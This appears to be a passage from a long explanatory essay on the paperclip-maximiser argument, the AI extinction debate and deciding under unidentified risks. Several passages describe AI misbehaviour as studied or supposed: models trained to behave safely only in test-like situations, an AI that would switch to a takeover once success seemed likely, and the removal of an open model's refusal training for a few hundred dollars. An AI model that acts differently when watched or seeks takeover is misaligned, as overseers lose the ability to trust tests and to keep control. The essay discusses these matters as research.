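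Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, telling it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. He makes a similar point about the agent that collected keys. That agent had learned only a small game, while a language model learns from text on almost every subject and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

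The usual reply is that an AI can understand a goal without having it, as in the earlier example of the AI that made people smile by manipulating their facial muscles. GPT-4o's refusal is also only an output, so it can't prove that GPT-4o has a good goal any more than a devious answer proves that OLMo-3 has a bad one. Menon and colleagues found a mild case of the gap between knowing and doing. Some models correctly identified the goal they were supposed to return to and invested new money in the right stocks, but failed to sell the old ones. This looks like clumsiness rather than a rival goal, so it shows only that a model can know its goal without fully acting on it. The models that learned to behave safely only in test-like situations are a more troubling example.

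The objection still has some force, because companies train language models to act on what people mean as well as to understand it, and the models usually do. This makes the factory version less plausible, since a carelessly worded request is no longer enough to produce a maximiser. It weakens the accidental version less, because there the problem comes from training rather than the wording of a request. OpenAI's models, for example, overused goblins even though they could presumably have explained that nobody wanted so many. But Thorstad is right that no known case of a goal going astray comes close to the scale of a catastrophe.

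### From today's models to a superintelligence

One limit on all these tests is the number of trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, but if each run had carried an independent 1 in 80 chance of drift, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. That may be good enough for an investment fund, but it is weak evidence of safety for a system where a single failure could be catastrophic.

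More trials wouldn't help if the system could recognise them. The ICML study shows that training can teach a model to behave well only in situations that look like tests. A more capable AI would presumably be better at spotting tests, so its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about how far to extrapolate measured trends. One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* told RobertM that measurements across models of different sizes should predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do. This is a reasonable starting point, since measured trends have been a good guide to how language models improve. But incoherence did not change consistently with size even among the models tested, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

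The hardest thing to test is what an AI would do if it had a real chance to take over. In the earlier worked example, the more cautious AI chose the safe plan when a takeover was unlikely to succeed, but with the same goal it would have switched once the chance was high enough. Any test run while it was weak would therefore have made it look harmless. Researchers can tell a model that it has a good chance of success, as Thorstad did when he asked GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent, but this shows only how the model responds to an imagined scenario. To observe the real choice, they would have to give it the power to take over.

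## How the argument and the example are used to win support

Today, people usually cite the paperclip story as a reason to slow AI down. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom instead concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

### One story, two policies

Bostrom argued that the danger to humanity depends partly on whether superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology arrives first. If superintelligence is possible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. He also worried that armies or terrorists would use advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers, whereas a friendly superintelligence that came first could protect people from nanotechnology.

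Suppose superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance (both figures are invented). With superintelligence first, the total risk is 20 per cent. With nanotechnology first, it is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years of research cut its risk from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent, waiting would be safer, even counting the danger from nanotechnology.

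MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes nearly the opposite position. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and it calls for an aggressive policy response. If the risk is 95 per cent now and a long delay would cut it to 50, waiting gives a total risk of 55 per cent with the same nanotechnology risk included, which is terrible but far better than 95. MIRI also thinks governments could prevent the gamble that Bostrom considered more or less unavoidable.

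The paperclip story is consistent with either policy because it contains none of these numbers. It can still be useful, but how useful depends on what people try to prove with it.

### Harm without malice

According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), Bostrom created the example to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence, which they tend to picture as something human, such as a very clever maths nerd. The product could be anything, not just paperclips, according to Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), which is based on an interview with Bostrom.

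The paperclip maximiser works well as a counterexample to the view that only a hostile machine could wipe out humanity. That view is a claim about every possible machine, so a single counterexample refutes it, and the counterexample can be imaginary as long as it is possible. The argument still depends on the orthogonality thesis, because people who reject that thesis will deny that such a machine is possible.

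Real cases also support the general point. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes how some bacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis about 2.4 billion years ago and began to release oxygen. The oxygen very likely poisoned many other forms of life and caused a mass extinction. Bacteria don't intend anything, so this enormous harm involved no malice. The paperclip story adds that intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such harm.

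This removes one reason for feeling safe, but it leaves open how dangerous AI is.

### Inferring other threats from the story

The paperclip story can also seem to be evidence for unidentified risks. If people once overlooked a danger this strange, there may be many more that nobody has thought of yet.

The trouble is that this generalises from one imagined case. Hearing the story should change someone's mind about unidentified threats only if people would be more likely to invent it in a world that contains many of them:

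odds afterwards = odds before × P(story | many threats) / P(story | few threats)

A philosopher could invent the paperclip maximiser as easily in a world with few hidden hazards as in a world with many, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the example leaves the odds of many hidden hazards about where they were. The discovery that CFCs destroy ozone raises those odds, because chemists were much more likely to make a discovery like that if the world contained many hidden hazards.

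A better argument is that the discovery of the danger from superintelligence is the real evidence, and the story only illustrates it. But this assumes that the danger is real, which many of the people it is meant to persuade doubt. Adding examples doesn't help either, because stories about staples, stamps or teaspoons would still be about a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

A story may also spread because it is easy to tell. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but warned that a risk isn't the greatest just because it is easy to talk about.

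### Treating the story as a forecast

A forecast that AI will destroy humanity in roughly this way needs a probability for each of the five assumptions behind it. The story assumes all five are true. The proofs and experiments covered so far are relevant to some of them, but nobody has used that evidence to produce a reliable estimate of the overall probability.

This matters when people use the story to tell others what to work on. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel worried about the message from effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He thought they sometimes implied that AI was so much more important than any other problem that people doing good work elsewhere should switch to it. He wanted the arguments "much more sussed out"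 first.

Specialists disagree about what sort of catastrophe a forecast should describe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another said that the most pressing risk is corporations using AI unethically, rather than an "evil AI", and a third complained that people expect a rogue machine instead of damage to society that builds up slowly. The paperclip story counters the idea that a dangerous AI must be evil, but it still directs attention to a single rogue machine.

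### The debate of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The next day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that experts have two broad worries: that people will turn AI into a weapon, and that people will lose control of it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

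*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report of 23 September published by ABC News, lists paperclip factories alongside an unstoppable disease and nuclear war in its opening sentence. The reporters could examine safeguards or incidents related to disease and nuclear war, but there are no comparable ones for paperclip factories. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had concluded that safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though they said this could change if AI became part of the decision chain. Anthropic had blocked a request for help with research that might have made the chikungunya virus more harmful.

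Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at describing how powerful AI could lead to extinction, and said he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they appeal to a "childish style of thinking". He suggested that AI companies like the arguments because they help with recruitment.

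The remark about recruitment may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound. Coxon had also just given up his job. Nielsen finds such explanations too glib for either side. He points out that many people who worry about extinction have turned down fortunes, and that the sceptics want to stay alive too. A resemblance to science fiction doesn't settle much either, since H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914. Guerrero-Saade has a stronger point if he means that a good plot can't replace evidence.

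In October the writer Erik J. Larson argued in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears". This is a good objection to the story as a forecast, but a weaker one to Bostrom's original purpose, which was to correct an intuition. Larson's own examples include Einstein's boyhood thought experiment about running alongside a beam of light. It helped lead to special relativity, but physicists accepted the theory because its predictions matched measurements.

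*AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an excerpt from Walsh's book *God AI* published on 5 December, uses the older story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. Walsh is concerned that a poorly thought-out prompt could lead an advanced AI to disaster in the same way. The Midas story resembles the factory version of the paperclip story and has the same weakness, which is that today's language models usually work out what people mean. It is also a poor illustration of Yudkowsky's accidental version.

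### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Coxon's difficulty goes beyond style. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen describes three paradoxes that hinder anyone trying to make a strong case about existential risk from superintelligence. He thinks they would arise whether the risk was real or "total baloney".

The most convincing way to show that something could end humanity would be to describe exactly how, but publishing working instructions would create the danger. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss vague arguments. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathises but thinks people should be glad of the vagueness.

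A sceptic can answer that secrecy adds nothing to an argument, since a false alarm with secret details would look the same. But it is often possible to explain a danger without explaining how to cause it. The scientists who warned about mirror life published a long technical report on why it could be so harmful, years before anyone could make it. Nielsen imagines putting questions to an all-knowing oracle, such as whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world. The question is precise and reveals nothing about how to build the device, but people's guesses about the answer vary enormously.

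Concrete scenarios have their own problem, which is that every detail invites a patch. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to help make and release a deadly virus, and he goes through the likely objections:

- **Developers will train the AI to refuse.** Nielsen replies that others can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make one open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.
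- **Nobody really wants to end the world.** The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.
- **Institutions will stop it.** Police, intelligence agencies and controls on laboratory equipment could all help. Nielsen considers this the best objection. He accepts that it will work in the short term, but he doubts that institutions can keep up with a superintelligence for long.

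A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on messaging around alignment with respect to advanced AI systems*, predicts that concrete scenarios will be "concretely discredited", and sometimes they should be. A ban on AI-run paperclip factories would be useless, because the next AI could make staples instead. But a reliable way to keep an AI's goals limited would remove a step that all these stories share, and it ought to make people less worried. If someone responds to a fix like that by inventing another scenario, it is fair to ask what evidence would change their mind.

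Another paradox is that a strong enough argument tends to prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone in the early 1940s had found a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. This is a success for the person giving the warning, but it makes it harder to judge later how reliable such warnings are, because a prevented disaster can look like a false alarm. The paradox hardly arises for unidentified risks, since nobody knows which action to avoid.

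The remaining paradox is that no route to extinction that a human can describe in detail requires superhuman intelligence. The paperclip story avoids this by leaving out how the machine takes over. A supporter can reply that the routes people can think of are only the minimum a superintelligence could manage. Its abilities would also have an upper limit, since, as Nielsen mentions, it couldn't break the laws of physics. A great deal could be possible between those limits, and "it would think of something" is too easy an answer to the question of what a superintelligence could do. Unidentified risks raise a similar problem, because any example that could persuade a doubter is no longer unidentified.

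Nielsen also thinks that the usual emphasis on rogue AI has backfired. People who can't believe that a machine would escape human control may dismiss existential risk from AI altogether, including the risk that people will use AI's power destructively. If he is right, the paperclip maximiser may put off some of the people it is meant to persuade.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

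People often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

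The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the complaint is right, they should also have reduced concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The changes in those ratings, compared with the control group, were:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
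|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood in the next ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not reappear in the third experiment, the largest. The rise of 0.18 is the only change in the table that remains clearly significant after the same correction. If anything, the headlines made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

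These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about present harms, at least straight away. But people answering a survey don't have to choose between concerns, whereas governments with limited time and research funders with limited money do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise says that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation are still an open question.

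*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the complaint into two claims: that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper questions whether the talk caused the investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

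No published experiment seems to test whether the paperclip story itself persuades people, and the evidence that it does is mostly anecdotal. *Outreach success intro to AI risk that has been successful*, an introduction posted on LessWrong, calls the paperclip maximiser a good first "intuition pump". One commenter liked the article but pointed out that he wasn't its intended audience, and wondered how people new to the topic would react.

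An experiment could test whether readers treat the paperclip story as a forecast rather than an illustration. Researchers could give some people the paperclip story and others a story about an AI that hates humanity, then ask both groups whether a dangerous AI has to be hostile and how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ideally, the paperclip story would change people's answers about hostility but leave their estimates of the likelihood roughly the same. If those estimates also rose sharply, readers would be treating the story as a forecast.

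### Whether larger stakes change people's priorities

The expected-utility argument for reducing existential risk relies on how much humanity could lose. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied whether this reasoning affects what people want society to do.

In the first survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority. For Chinese participants, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When extinction was the only issue mentioned, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came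 sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This made the much larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median probability they required for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday issues, their preferences barely changed. On a scale from −3 to +3, where +3 meant strongly favouring extinction prevention, they averaged 0.64, against 0.54 in the control group, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

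In another experiment, with 568 Americans, a 10 to 15 minute lesson in expected-value reasoning didn't change participants' priorities either. One short lesson is a limited test, but the result suggests that people don't reject the argument merely because nobody has explained the multiplication to them.

People who already work on existential risk may be a poor guide to what persuades everyone else. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports that laypeople, when asked without further prompting, don't judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. In a group of 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, most did judge extinction to be uniquely bad. They may have joined the cause because they already felt this way, so the comparison doesn't show that the cause's arguments changed their minds.

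### Pascal's mugging

If large enough stakes can outweigh any doubt, the argument also supports absurd conclusions. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to a quadrillion or more happy days of life. Pascal hands over the wallet because even a minute chance that the mugger is honest now seems to justify paying.

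If p is the probability that the mugger keeps his promise, V is the value of what he promises and c is the value of the wallet, Pascal should pay whenever

p × V > c

The mugger's trick works only if the promised value V grows faster than its probability p shrinks. If a promise ten times as large is also ten times harder to believe, the product stays the same, and if it is a hundred times harder to believe, the product falls. Another defence is to limit how valuable any outcome can be, which is the same remedy as capping the paperclip maximiser's goal. An uncapped maximiser would be especially vulnerable to the mugger because it would gamble everything on a tiny chance of success.

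Critics of work on existential risk sometimes call it a Pascal's mugging, an argument that uses enormous stakes to justify acting on a tiny probability. Some of the writing invites this criticism. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* aims to convince readers only that its scenarios are "likely enough to take very seriously, given the stakes". That is reasonable if "likely enough" means something like 1 per cent, but not if any probability above zero counts.

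One way to tell whether an argument is a Pascal's mugging is to leave out future generations and see whether it still holds. Even the lower published estimate for unidentified risks was 0.1 per cent over a century. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is enough to take the risk seriously. The estimate is more open to criticism than the multiplication, because it is little more than a judgement. MIRI's case isn't a mugging either, because MIRI thinks extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods.

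The charge is stronger when the tiny number is the effect of an action. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives if future people are counted. If only the eight billion people alive now are counted, it is worth 80 lives. That may still justify the action, but only if someone can tell that it reduces the risk by that much, rather than having no effect or increasing the risk slightly.

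An appeal for support isn't a Pascal's mugging just because each person's contribution is small. One voter hardly ever decides an election, but a campaign can have a good chance of winning it, and one donor to a large research programme is in a similar position. The important question is whether there is decent evidence that the whole programme would work. For a known danger such as asteroids, astronomers can count the objects they have found. Someone raising money against an unidentified threat has to explain how the work would help against a danger that nobody can describe, and claiming larger stakes doesn't explain this.

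## What can be done about a threat nobody can name

Calculating expected utility requires a list of possible outcomes. An unidentified danger is by definition not on that list, so anyone who wants to act against it first has to decide how to make choices with an incomplete one.

### Adding a column for "something else"

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) draw a decision as a table, with a row for each action and a column for each way the world might be. In one example, loosely based on events in 1920s Australia, a conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and could release a moth that may eat it. Her table has one column in which the moth eats the cactus and another in which it doesn't. She hasn't thought of a third possibility, that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. The real moth ate the cactus, as people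 had hoped, but some other attempts to control Australian pests by releasing another species ended badly.

The obvious repair is to add a catch-all column. Steele and Stefánsson do this for solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and they head the extra column with two question marks. Suppose the outcomes that a policymaker can describe have a total probability of 90 per cent and are worth 10 points on average, compared with doing nothing. The catch-all gets the other 10 per cent and has an unknown value u:

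EU = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u

The result is negative only if u is below −90. A policymaker who favours geoengineering in every case she can describe can therefore reject it without contradicting herself. Rejecting it implies that she expects the unknown outcomes to be at least nine times as bad as the described ones are good.

This makes her caution explicit but doesn't show whether −90 is reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she could look at how earlier technologies turned out, since their unforeseen effects have often disrupted nature and society. Surprises can also be pleasant, as when people go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film they didn't know existed.

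Steele and Stefánsson leave out the catch-all for people who don't suspect that anything is missing, and they doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of "all other ways the world might be". De Canson replies in *On Algebra Relativisation* with the example of someone who can name only two film genres, thrillers and comedies. Without a catch-all, the model gives "thriller or comedy" a probability of 1, so she should be willing to bet her life on it. That is absurd unless she believes that no other genre could exist. De Canson concludes that a model needs a catch-all whenever a person's list doesn't cover everything they think possible, even if they aren't thinking about the gap.

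The disagreement matters little for existential risk, because people who list threats usually suspect they have missed some, and in that case both views include a catch-all for the rest. Deciding what value to give the catch-all is much harder than deciding whether to include it.

### Changing one's mind when a new possibility appears

One natural rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, is that learning of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Someone who thought nuclear war was twice as likely as a pandemic to end civilisation would still think so after hearing about mirror life.

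Steele and Stefánsson reject the general rule that learning of a new possibility should leave the relative likelihoods of the old ones unchanged. A man who sees his partner visiting a friend might suspect an affair, then realise that the two could be planning a surprise party. A party would also explain the visit, so he should now think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, learning in 1983 that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight was a reason to worry more about nuclear war relative to pandemics. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs should stay fixed when a new possibility comes to light.

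They do defend a rule for people who expect to learn of new possibilities. Such a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, if only their awareness changes. Suppose a researcher puts the risk from currently unidentified threats at 3 per cent, but expects ten years of study to leave her at either 1 or 7 per cent, with equal chances. The average is 4 per cent, so that should be her estimate now. If it isn't, a bookmaker who knows her beliefs could offer her a series of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss.

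People can often predict that they will be surprised without being able to say by what. Steele and Stefánsson mention two warning signs: a situation unlike anything people have experienced, and one so complex that similar situations have produced surprises before. When scientists first sent messages between computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, people could sensibly have expected surprises, though few foresaw pocket computers. This is a reason to give geoengineering a larger catch-all than a new brand of paint. But the signs only help to rank situations by how likely they are to produce surprises, and they don't show whether the surprises will be good or bad.

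### DiGiovanni's challenge

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks nobody can tell what would help. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that consequences people haven't conceived of could make almost any measure help or harm overall. He addresses people who judge actions by their effects on everyone, however distant in space or time.

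One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. This research might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also make AI companies complacent or increase the chance of a great-power war fought with new weapons. He guesses that it could lower the probability of a takeover by up to 2 percentage points or raise it by up to 1. He admits that he made these numbers up, and says that nobody has good reason to choose a narrower range.

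Even a successful intervention could turn out badly. Preventing an AI takeover improves the future only if the people who then control it use it better than the AI would have. DiGiovanni thinks this comparison is unclear because "human" and "AI" futures are both such broad categories, though most people would assume that humans would do better.

The considerations people have discovered may not be representative of those they have missed. Someone eager to act may think mainly of reasons to act, while a cautious person may think mainly of dangers. DiGiovanni sees no way to work out which bias is larger.

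He therefore considers every probability distribution that fits the evidence, instead of choosing one. On his rule, measure A is better than measure B only if A has the higher expected value under all of them. If A has the higher expected value under some distributions and B under others, the rule ranks neither above the other.

Suppose a measure removes 1 percentage point of known existential risk. It also has unknown effects, which change the risk by u points on average. Different reasonable distributions put u anywhere from −2 to +2, where a positive number means more risk. The total change in risk is

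−1 + u

| Treatment of the unknown effects | Change in total risk, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assume they average 0 | −1 | Go ahead |
| Assume they average +0.5 | −0.5 | Go ahead |
| Assume they average +1.5 | +0.5 | Don't |
| Keep the whole range | −3 to +1 | None |

The measure reduces risk as long as its unknown effects average less than +1, so they don't have to cancel out exactly. If the reasonable range were only −0.9 to +0.9, DiGiovanni's rule would approve the measure too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how wide the range should be.

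The rule is also very sensitive to the ends of the range. If the upper end is +0.99, the measure is definitely better than doing nothing, but if it is +1.01, there is no verdict. This sensitivity is a reason to doubt the rule, though it doesn't show that the right range is narrow.

DiGiovanni (2026) says in *Cluelessness* that people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up consequences across the universe. A government that wants to protect only people alive today has far fewer consequences to consider. The challenge from cluelessness is therefore most serious for arguments that rely on the trillions of people who might live in the future, such as Bostrom's expected-utility calculation.

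### Attempts to answer it

In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred invited essays that criticised DiGiovanni's argument or said what altruists should do if it is right (*Announcing*, 2026). They offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer, but nobody won that prize. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

The simplest answer is that a measure's unknown effects cancel out. If we have no idea whether they are good or bad, we have no more reason to expect one than the other, so we should count them as zero. DiGiovanni replies that this balance can't survive the discovery of even one new danger in a measure, because the discovery gives people some evidence about what else they have missed.

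Arepo, a commenter on the competition announcement, was not persuaded by this. He would change his estimate when he learned something and count the remaining unknowns as zero until then. This policy is consistent, and it fits Steele and Stefánsson's rule as long as he doesn't expect future discoveries to move his estimate in a particular direction. But people have already made many such discoveries, some encouraging and some not, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think they balance. He objects to choosing zero because it is as arbitrary as any other precise number. Arepo answers that precise estimates work well in everyday decisions and that the long term is no different in principle from the short term.

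Another reply is to use strategies that have worked before. Someone in 1800 who wanted to help later generations would have done well to promote peace and scientific knowledge, even without foreseeing computers or antibiotics. The same strategies may work for dangers that nobody can foresee today. However, successes are easy to pick out in hindsight. Replacing poisonous gases with stable, seemingly harmless ones was also a sensible strategy, but it led to CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. DiGiovanni adds that people trying to improve the distant future keep discovering reasons why an apparently good action is bad. He suggests comparing how forecasting methods perform in fields where such discoveries have been rare and in fields where they have been common, which would at least show which methods work best under these conditions.

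A third approach is to prefer measures that help in many different scenarios. This is more than a rule of thumb if there are fewer ways for people to die than possible causes of disaster. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, and so might an unidentified danger. Stored food would help in each case. DiGiovanni objects that a rule of thumb can't justify a choice without some reason to think it tracks the consequences. Because different disasters can kill people in the same way, there is such a reason when the goal is survival over the next few years, but it doesn't extend to the total value of the distant future.

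Another possible response is to leave out the effects that nobody can judge. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous competition entry, describes a version of this idea that sets aside every person for whom it is unclear which action would be better, then adds up the effects on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks that accepting this kind of reasoning would arguably mean giving priority to near-term problems. That would still favour stored food, but it would remove most of the reason for treating extinction as uniquely important.

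*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry, points out that it's unclear when people understand a decision well enough to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni draws the line where the verdict starts to depend on arbitrary choices about missing details. In the worked example, that happens when the range extends past +1. The definition is clear, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable range, and that decision may be as arbitrary as choosing a best guess.

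None of the replies proves that a particular measure will do more good than harm across the whole future. If the aim is only to keep people alive and civilisation working, it is reasonable to act on a best guess and to be wary of measures with large or irreversible side effects. Proposals for dealing with unidentified risks differ greatly in how large and how reversible their side effects would be.

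### Looking for hazards

The most direct proposal is to search for the missing dangers. Sinclair-Desgagné offers a formal method that uses the table of objects and attributes described earlier:

1. Mark the blank cells, where an object is not known to have an attribute.
2. Group the blanks, for example by collecting all the objects that lack the same set of attributes.
3. Examine each group, and the smaller combinations inside it, for a link that might turn out to be real.
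4. If one is real, investigate it further, because it may lead to new objects or attributes as well.

By about 1970, for instance, chemists knew that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone. In a table of chemicals and their effects, the cell for whether CFCs destroy ozone would have been blank. Someone checking the blanks might have asked that question, which Molina and Rowland answered in 1974.

Sinclair-Desgagné proves that any new link between known objects and known attributes must lie among the blanks in a table of the two. This is almost true by definition, and it leaves many blanks to search. His small example has four blanks among three objects and three attributes, and a later discovery fills one of them. A table of 1,000 substances and 100 properties, with ten crosses in each row, would have 90,000 blanks, before considering combinations. He acknowledges that the computation could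 be a problem and that the method's practical value "remains to be seen".

The method also works only if the discovery includes at least one new link between things already in the table. It could therefore help find a danger that already exists or an unexpected combination of familiar technologies, but it can't find a new technology that does harm through an effect nobody has heard of.

Better evidence supports less formal searches. Specialists from several fields examined mirror life together, and Crutzen's work on forest fires helped reveal nuclear winter. Both cases favour broad research and conversations between fields over a single office for unknown threats. The main danger of searching is that someone may discover how to cause a catastrophe and publish it.

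### Monitoring, assessment and coordination

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, the source of the 0.1 per cent estimate for unknown risks, recommended early warning systems and better risk assessments that include extreme outcomes as well as likely ones. It also proposed international networks of leaders and suggested exploring a new global organisation for such risks.

Monitoring can detect dangers that develop slowly and leave measurable traces, even if nobody knows what to look for. Routine ozone measurements in Antarctica revealed the ozone hole. Satellite software had treated the same low readings as probable errors, which shows that a useful early warning system also needs people with time to investigate strange results. No monitoring system would give much warning of a physics experiment that destroyed the planet in an instant.

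Better risk assessment can stop people from treating a list of dangers as complete, though it can't discover a new danger by itself. The fault-tree experiments give some support for including an explicit entry for other causes, but they also suggest that people will underestimate its probability.

Coordination helps only after somebody has noticed the danger. Governments agreed quickly to limit CFCs, but they knew which chemicals to restrict, and industry could develop substitutes. An international body responsible for unknown risks would have neither advantage, so it would be useful mainly for shortening the delay between discovering a risk and responding to it.

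### Surviving a disaster whatever causes it

For a disaster to cause extinction, it has to start, spread around the world and then kill everyone who survived the initial damage. The probability is the product of three factors:

P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(spreads worldwide) × P(kills the survivors)

The first factor is hard to reduce without knowing the cause. The last factor is easier to reduce, because survivors of very different disasters need many of the same things, such as food, clean water, seeds, tools and technical knowledge. Halving the last factor would halve the risk of extinction from every disaster that works this way, including unidentified ones.

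The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway provides some evidence, on a smaller scale, that people can prepare for a threat without predicting it. The vault stores copies of seeds from collections around the world, in case a collection is lost for any reason. In 2015 an agricultural research centre made the first withdrawal, after the Syrian civil war cut it off from its seed bank near Aleppo. It used the seeds to start rebuilding its collection elsewhere.

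The research centre could rely on help from a functioning outside world, which survivors of a global catastrophe would not have. Stockpiles would be useless if a hostile superintelligence searched for survivors or the atmosphere caught fire. They also would not prevent a permanent dictatorship, in which most people survive but humanity's potential is lost. Still, their side effects are fairly small. The most worrying is that leaders with well-stocked shelters might be more willing to risk a war.

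### Surveillance and world government

In his 2019 paper on the urn of inventions, Bostrom considers much more drastic protection. He argues that if an ordinary person could destroy a city with household materials, civilisation would need policing good enough to stop almost everyone who tried, and a world government or something similar to settle conflicts between states. He describes an extreme version of this policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officials watch anything suspicious.

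Such a system might work against some unidentified threats, because officials could notice people building a strange device even without a prior description of it. It would work much less well against a technology with a hidden flaw, because officials might approve the technology and a world government could introduce it everywhere at once.

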